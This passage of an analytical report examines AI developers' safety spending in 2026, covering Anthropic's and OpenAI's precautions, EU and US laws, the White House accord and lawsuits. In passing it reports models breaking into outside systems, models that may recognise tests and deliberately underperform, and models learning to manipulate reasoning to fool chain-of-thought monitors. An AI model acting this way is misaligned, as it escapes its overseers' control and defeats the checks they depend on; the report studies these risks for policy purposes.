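Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable successors. This would delay capability research only slightly. If the new model made that research 20% faster, researchers who had to use the old model for 14 days would lose the equivalent of 2.8 days' work. Safety researchers can use the new model during the wait, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, which gives them a short head start. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay capability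 research far more.

### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so the rise was worth around $90 billion. It could encourage anyone who hopes that investors reward caution.

However, investors had other news to react to. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic's AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which suggested unusually capable models. Amodei's essay also called for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals, which investors might welcome because they would protect Anthropic's position.

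The shares had also been volatile. Scripps News put the company's value at $2 trillion on its first day of trading, less than two weeks earlier, though the two valuations may count shares differently. AI stocks in general had been falling. After such a large and rapid drop, a share price can easily recover 7% in a morning for reasons unrelated to safety.

A better test would subtract the average change in similar companies' shares on the same day. If those had risen 5%, only two percentage points would be left to explain. The result would still be a single observation.

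The rise is at most evidence against the fear that shareholders will punish any delay. A six-week delay matters little to investors who value a company on decades of future profit, and a company that says it can wait may look confident. The rise doesn't show how investors would react to a year's pause or a permanent doubling of the safety budget. When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, technology shares fell sharply.

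### Google, Meta and xAI

There is much less evidence about the other large developers. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

Meta attributed its incident to a setup mistake in an outside security firm's test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the two companies in its headline, but the headline doesn't show how much either spends on safety. Google's long silence about its May incidents is more informative, because a company that keeps an incident private does not have to explain to customers or regulators what it has changed. It is therefore under less pressure to spend on safety.

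Elon Musk, who leads xAI, responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying "Dario is right" but proposed no policy of his own, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its computing infrastructure and develop AI. thezvi wrote in August that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had no safety team. This is one critic's claim, and any of these three companies could have increased safety spending without announcing it.

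If they have not, OpenAI and Anthropic are bearing a cost that their rivals avoid. In the racing models described earlier, this is when a careful developer faces the most pressure to cut its precautions again.

### Were the earlier budgets too small?

thezvi argues that the pauses exposed years of underinvestment. On this view, OpenAI had spent so little on alignment, oversight and infrastructure that the neglect was damaging its own business, and the same was true across the industry, even at Anthropic. Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, was more cheerful. He thought OpenAI was simply acting in its own interest, since no company wants to train models that sabotage their own usefulness and expose it to lawsuits, and that the system was therefore working. thezvi replied that a company can respond to such incentives far too late.

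The gap in OpenAI's monitoring is the best evidence for thezvi's view. OpenAI already monitored some of its models' work before July, and afterwards it extended the monitoring within weeks, at a cost it was willing to accept. Limiting its models' internet access was also a familiar precaution in computer security. The company could have taken both measures earlier, and the tests it left unmonitored involved models with hacking skills.

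A defender of the companies could reply that precautions should grow with the danger, and that a model that cannot break into anything does not need an extra 20% spent on monitoring it. OpenAI wrote much of its safety framework in 2023, when such risks were still theoretical, and it restricted Astra as soon as it had evidence that the model might be dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argued that the facts had changed. AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, it said, and investing in risk prevention was no longer enough unless development also slowed.

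Anthropic's conduct supports this defence better than OpenAI's does. Anthropic started moving engineers in April, and Amodei said that the November delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible fear of one. A company that only reacts to embarrassment would have had little reason to do either, although safety researchers were publicly criticising Anthropic by November.

Anthropic's security work could reflect either earlier neglect or a drop in the cost of finding flaws. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. Those flaws existed before anyone looked for them, much like deferred maintenance. But Amodei said that AI tools were finding flaws on this scale throughout the industry. Without such tools, a search this thorough would have been far more expensive. Spending more once a precaution becomes cheaper is sensible and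 does not prove earlier neglect.

OpenAI's incomplete monitoring before July looks like under-provision. The restrictions on Astra and Anthropic's training delay look more like reasonable responses to new information. Neither company has been shown to have deliberately underfunded safety. That would require evidence that someone asked for wider monitoring or stronger isolation and that a manager who understood the risk refused. PG&E's budget papers contained such refusals. Comparable records from the AI developers, if they exist, are not public.

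If the neglect did hurt the developers themselves, the fact that harm fell on outsiders cannot fully explain it, because even a selfish company would have paid for precautions that saved it money. A better explanation is haste or the kind of drift that let the Lima refinery waste butane for years.

### Will the increases last?

Several of the changes were meant to be temporary. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's product engineers could return to their old jobs once they had met the security criteria. The Next Web reported that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

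Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the companies needed predictable and verifiable limits on their pace rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Monitoring catches models that are already misbehaving, and a company that spends heavily on it may have less left to find out why its training produces such models. Chemical plants had a similar problem when repairs took mechanics away from planned maintenance.

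Still, some changes have outlasted the initial publicity. In late September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring every internal deployment in which its frontier models used tools, and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or release. Four months after the summer's disclosures, Anthropic announced the transfer of more than 100 staff.

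How long each change lasts will probably depend on what a company could save by reversing it. Anthropic's restricted computing clusters and OpenAI's isolated networks took a lot of work to set up, and dismantling them would recover little of the cost. Monitoring is a daily expense, and a manager could reduce it by setting the detectors to escalate fewer cases. Staff can return one at a time to building models, without an announcement. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted only about ten months after a very public launch.

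In the autumn, Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but giving them less access than promised, because full access was expensive and exposed trade secrets.

Pressure from employees may last longer than pressure from news coverage. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September, after the petition and several resignations, that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other companies. Competition for recruits could also help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always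 become more interested in the practice. This gives employers more reason to maintain safety work that recruits can see than to fund work they cannot.

A constant safety budget may provide less protection over time. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) warned that this method is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out. If a monitor catches 90% of serious violations one year and 70% the next, three times as many get through, even though the company spends the same 20% on safety.

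Training could make this worse. In an exchange that thezvi quotes, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether stopping only the runs that the monitor catches would teach models to fool it. Micah Carroll replied that OpenAI was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out.

Anthropic estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety during a week that ended the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. That estimate is a useful baseline. If the company keeps the same definitions, a figure from the summer of 2027 would show whether safety's share of compute also rose after the company moved more than 100 people to safety work, and whether the increase lasted.

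## Laws and agreements that bear on AI safety budgets

No law in force in December 2026 sets how much an AI developer must spend on safety. A law can still affect the budget if it requires developers to devote some resources to safety, makes their spending visible to outsiders, or makes a shortfall expensive. The table checks the main laws and agreements for each of these effects.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Requires safety resources? | Makes spending visible? | Penalty for a shortfall |
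|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | Yes, "appropriate" ones | To the regulator, if it asks | Possible fine under the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No | Only for breaking a published framework or misleading people |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No | Similar to California's |
| Attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI | In force since October 2025 | No set amount | No | None for low spending alone |
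| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | An internal team and an outside auditor, of no set size | No | None |

### Europe's duty to provide resources

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect public health, public security or society as a whole. The European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice that describes how to do this. Developers may comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

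Measure 8.2 of that chapter requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, information and compute, and they must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The Code defines "appropriate" resources as those suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

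The amount the Code requires depends on how dangerous a company's models are, unlike a fixed share of research spending. But the Code gives no figure, so it is as vague as the "adequately resourced" test that American prosecutors apply to compliance programmes, and a regulator will find it hard to prove that a company spent too little.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If that company saved $100 million a year by underfunding safety, the saving would exceed the expected fine only if the yearly chance of the maximum fine were below about 7%. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission would have to prove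 a breach of the Act itself.

The Code could also help the Commission find that proof. Signatories must record the key decisions in their risk management and give those records to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office could ask who requested more compute for safety and who refused it, the kind of information found in PG&E's budget papers after San Bruno. Signatories have some discretion over which decisions count as "key", and the public sees only summaries of their frameworks and model reports.

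Another measure affects who can defend the safety budget. A large signatory is presumed to have divided responsibilities properly only if it has an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or products. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. That arrangement would not meet the condition by itself, but OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else.

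### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require the framework to cover money, staff or compute for safety.

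SB 53 affects a developer's safety spending only through what the developer chooses to say about it. A company whose framework promised 10% of its research compute to safety would break the law by providing 5%. The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If this rule had existed in 2024, it might have applied to Altman's description of OpenAI's 20% promise, although he could have argued that he believed what he said.

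Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. He says the weaker document contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. A developer could likewise put an ambitious safety spending target in a blog post and leave it out of the framework that the state can enforce.

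The penalty is too small to change a large developer's budget. Only the attorney general can seek it, and it cannot exceed $1 million per violation. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research compute and moves 1% of that from safety to other work, the other work gains $100 million, and the state would have to prove a hundred violations to cancel the gain. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

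Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called that a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The break-in was not covered because the law's definition of an incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe (harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage). A model that deceives its developer to escape control can also qualify, but only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

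The EU Code sets a lower threshold for reporting. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and must provide adequate resources for tracking and reporting incidents. These requirements make it harder for developers to save money by not looking for incidents, though the reports go to officials, not the public.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires published frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these states has set a minimum safety budget.

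*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies know most about the technology, so the state lets them design their own precautions and then checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues concede that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment and better incident reports. Even with these improvements, the approach would be hard to apply to safety budgets, because companies make few claims about spending that the state could check.

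### Who may reveal a shortfall

Employees exposed the shortage of compute on OpenAI's Superalignment team, so whistleblower protections may do more for safety budgets than rules on frameworks. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

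The whistleblower protection may not cover employees who decide safety budgets. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes a safety researcher but not the finance manager who allocates compute. That manager could still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a violation. Legislators removed contractors from the final bill, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

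Protection under SB 53 also depends on what an employee reports. A team that receives a tenth of the compute it asked for may not have found a specific danger, and its employer may not have broken the act. The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists, so the people who spoke to Fortune about the Superalignment team would have gained little from it.

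SB 53 could still help bad news reach the people who approve budgets. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. At TD Bank, managers were slow to pass staffing requests up to senior executives. A similar channel would have made such delays harder if someone had been willing to report the problem.

The EU Code describes wider protection for anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk that they learned while working for a signatory. However, it lists this protection only as an example of a healthy risk culture, so signatories have more freedom to depart from it.

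### OpenAI's restructuring and the White House accord

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose this if OpenAI met certain conditions. The corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on matters of safety and security. A safety committee at the foundation can require precautions and stop the release of a model.

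These conditions are stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must balance profit against the public interest. Under them, OpenAI's directors could not properly use investors' preference for a new product as a reason to deny compute to safety researchers. But the conditions help only if a refusal counts as a safety matter and reaches the board. OpenAI's managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests in routine compute reviews, and the directors might never see such a decision. The attorneys general did not announce a minimum for safety spending, which would have alerted the directors to a shortfall.

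The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
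- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no penalties and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, no common auditor or testing method. Auditors must judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. A monitoring system that covers a tenth of a company's risky experiments could pass the audit if the company intended it to cover a tenth. The monitor overseeing TD Bank, by contrast, must consider whether the bank has enough compliance staff and technology.

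Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's most useful part for safety budgets is probably the board committee. The committee could ask to see every refused request, but the accord does not require it to.

### Negligence and the precautions nobody bought

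Courts can order a company to pay damages after its underfunding of safety has hurt someone. In a negligence case, the court examines a specific precaution, not the safety budget as a whole. The victim has to identify a precaution that the company failed to take, and show that a reasonable company would have taken it and that it would have prevented the harm.

Suppose wider monitoring would cost a developer $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a break-in that does $300 million of damage from 30% to 10%. It would prevent $60 million of expected damage a year, more than it costs, so Judge Hand's test requires it. The hardest thing for a victim to prove would be that the monitoring would have caught the particular break-in that harmed them. If the company had refused a request for the same monitoring, the refusal would be powerful evidence that it knew of the risk and what could be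 done about it.

A developer cannot escape liability just by showing that its rivals spent equally little. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey after missing storm warnings because they had no working radio sets. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. The principle suits AI because competition may push every developer to skimp on the same precaution.

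California also bars developers from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the complaint described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). But negligence law requires an injured claimant, so it does little about a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

### The suits of 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one.

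Such an order would not require anyone to spend more on safety. It would end the main competing use of research compute, but the companies could use the freed processors to serve customers. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property themselves. They say the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a case a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

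The companies may argue that the decision does not belong to a court. A Hawaii resident sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it was safe, citing the 20% promise among the commitments he thought the company had abandoned. According to his article in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president.

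California's own suit bears more directly on safety spending. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of "knowingly" testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He called the Hugging Face break-in the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed before safety. The suit relies on general law, so it can address an incident that SB 53 missed.

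If Bonta proves this, he will come close to proving deliberate underfunding. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began breaking into outside systems. A warning may not include a request for money, and executives can reject one because they honestly think it is mistaken. But if staff asked for better isolation or monitoring and managers refused because of the cost or delay, the case would resemble PG&E's. Bonta says OpenAI has not answered his office's detailed questions. The company had earlier called the break-in a "warning shot" and said it was investing significantly more in safeguards.

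Other states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and some also want limits on its future models. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, seeking penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied to Florida that rules should apply to the entire industry, not just one company. That is a fair point if competition causes the underfunding, since an order against OpenAI alone would not bind its rivals.

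These suits may help safety budgets most before any verdict, because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Those documents could include the requests, refusals and compute allocations that no current law requires developers to publish. A settlement could end the suits before the documents are handed over.

### Tests, evaluators and waiting periods

In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. None sets a minimum for safety spending. Instead, they would impose consequences on developers that neglect safety.

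Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company. The risk of delay would give executives a reason to pay for safeguards, as Anthropic's 2023 pledge did before the company abandoned it. A legal requirement would be stronger than such a pledge because it would also delay careless rivals.

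Tests can miss neglect, as California's audits of PG&E's pipeline programme did. The EU Code also warns that an AI model may recognise a test and deliberately perform badly. A testing law would therefore have to guarantee testers enough time and access.

Amodei also wants every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. Under the version he proposed in September, they would have desks, badges, company computers and the same kind of access as the company's own risk staff. They could publish their findings, and the company could remove sensitive information but would have no other editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

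TD Bank's examiners did not make it deliver the monitoring it had promised, so experience with banks is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. Evaluators need someone who has the power to act on their findings. They also need access to budgets, which a company's own risk staff may not have. A law could provide that access by including compute requests and refusals in the records that companies must show evaluators.

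Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. One proposal would require every frontier developer to do the same, but for 60 to 90 days. If the new model made capability research 20% faster, capability researchers would lose the equivalent of 18 days' work over a 90-day wait.

This would make safety research more productive relative to capability research, and so strengthen the case for giving it compute. But a team that wanted the new model early could claim the exemption by describing its project as safety work. A wait also would not by itself move compute to safety, just as OpenAI's restriction of Astra did not.

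Amodei would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until their safety and security had improved to match. He doesn't specify the thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. Like the cap on TD Bank's assets, this restriction would keep costing a company money until it fixed the problem. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable AI is safe.

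Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, responded that "laws are better" than blog posts (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Without waiting for Congress, California recommended state legislation on 18 November that would include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

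### Minimum shares, published figures and insurance

A law could require that a third of AI research spending go to safety and ethical use, the share that Bengio and colleagues propose. It would need a narrow definition of safety work and auditors who could check individual projects, to prevent the kind of relabelling that accountants recommend to New York's nursing homes. Even then, developers might respond by speeding up their capability research, as the labs in Gan's model do.

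A gentler rule would forbid each developer from cutting its safety spending below its own recent average. This could protect safety teams in a bad year, and legislators would not have to guess the right share to require. But the rule would demand least from the companies that had spent least, and it would give every company a reason to keep its spending low until the law took effect.

A more modest step would be for developers to publish their compute shares in their SB 53 frameworks, as Dean and Larsen suggest. The act's ban on misleading statements would then cover those figures. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 might make this easier. It would regulate developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. To apply the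 research threshold, a regulator would have to know a company's research spending, and could then ask how much of it went to safety.

If a company published the share of its resources that goes to safety, the figure would still be hard to interpret without knowing what its safety teams had requested. If companies had to disclose those requests too, managers might discourage large ones, as managers at TD Bank did informally. An evaluator would therefore have to talk to the researchers as well as read the disclosures.

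Compulsory insurance would help with a limited range of accidents. Anthropic can pay for a $1 billion accident without insurance, so requiring it to carry $1 billion of cover would hardly change its incentives. A small developer with $50 million in assets would have to pay premiums for losses that it can now leave to its victims. Insurance could not make any developer bear the cost of a catastrophe too large for insurers to cover.

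Insurers would encourage only the precautions they could observe. They could check how much of a developer's computing is monitored and charge a lower premium when more of it is. Judging the quality of its alignment research would be much harder. The developer might then move money from alignment research to monitoring, which would make ordinary accidents less likely but could leave it less prepared for more capable models.

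### Would input rules reward spending instead of safety?

The main objection to rules about budgets is that the public wants safe AI, and spending does not guarantee it. Maintenance spending at Texas City, for example, was high before the explosion. Early rules can also require the wrong things. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers.

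Defenders of rules on safety spending can reply that results are an even worse guide than spending to the risk of rare disasters, since a developer that has never caused a catastrophe may have been careful or lucky. Safety test results are more useful, but companies can train models to pass known tests. A regulator that ignores spending also loses evidence that can distinguish a deliberate cut from an honest mistake.

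Companies could relabel other costs as safety spending, which is a strong objection to a fixed minimum but a much weaker one to disclosure. Managers who must reach a minimum have a reason to find costs that count towards it. Relabelling gains the company less if investigators use the figure only to decide where to look, because they can ask what the money bought and what the safety team went without. Europe's requirement that companies provide "appropriate" resources could work this way if the AI Office asks for the records.

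### Do the rules protect the largest developers?

Another objection is that large developers want regulation because it burdens their rivals, a form of regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that when rules are made for laboratories that can afford large legal teams, established companies get to write them and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to this accusation.

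Most of the rules exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and the people who drafted the EU's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The objection has more force for a company just above the threshold. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Rules whose cost rises with a company's compute, such as a monitoring requirement, would burden the two more equally.

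The history of SB 53 does not fit the theory well. Anthropic supported the bill, but two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Late changes lowered the penalties and kept assessments of internally used models out of public view. The more immediate danger for safety budgets is that large developers will weaken the rules that apply to them.

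Federal law could further weaken state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a White House proposal would replace state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). thezvi criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic partly because it would have overridden so much state law that it might have been no better than passing nothing. In November Amodei took a better position, that federal rules should be a minimum which states can exceed and should not shield companies from lawsuits.

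Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan column, claims that money, personal relationships and the effective altruism movement tie the AI safety field to Anthropic, so outside auditors would really be its associates. The column treats these ties as proof of a plan to control the industry. Even without such a plan, the conflict of interest is a problem, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them move between companies, research groups and government. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

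The EU Code requires an independent outside evaluator to have no financial dependence on the developer. Governments could go further by choosing the evaluators themselves and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers. An evaluator could then report that a company had given its safety team too little compute without risking the loss of a client.
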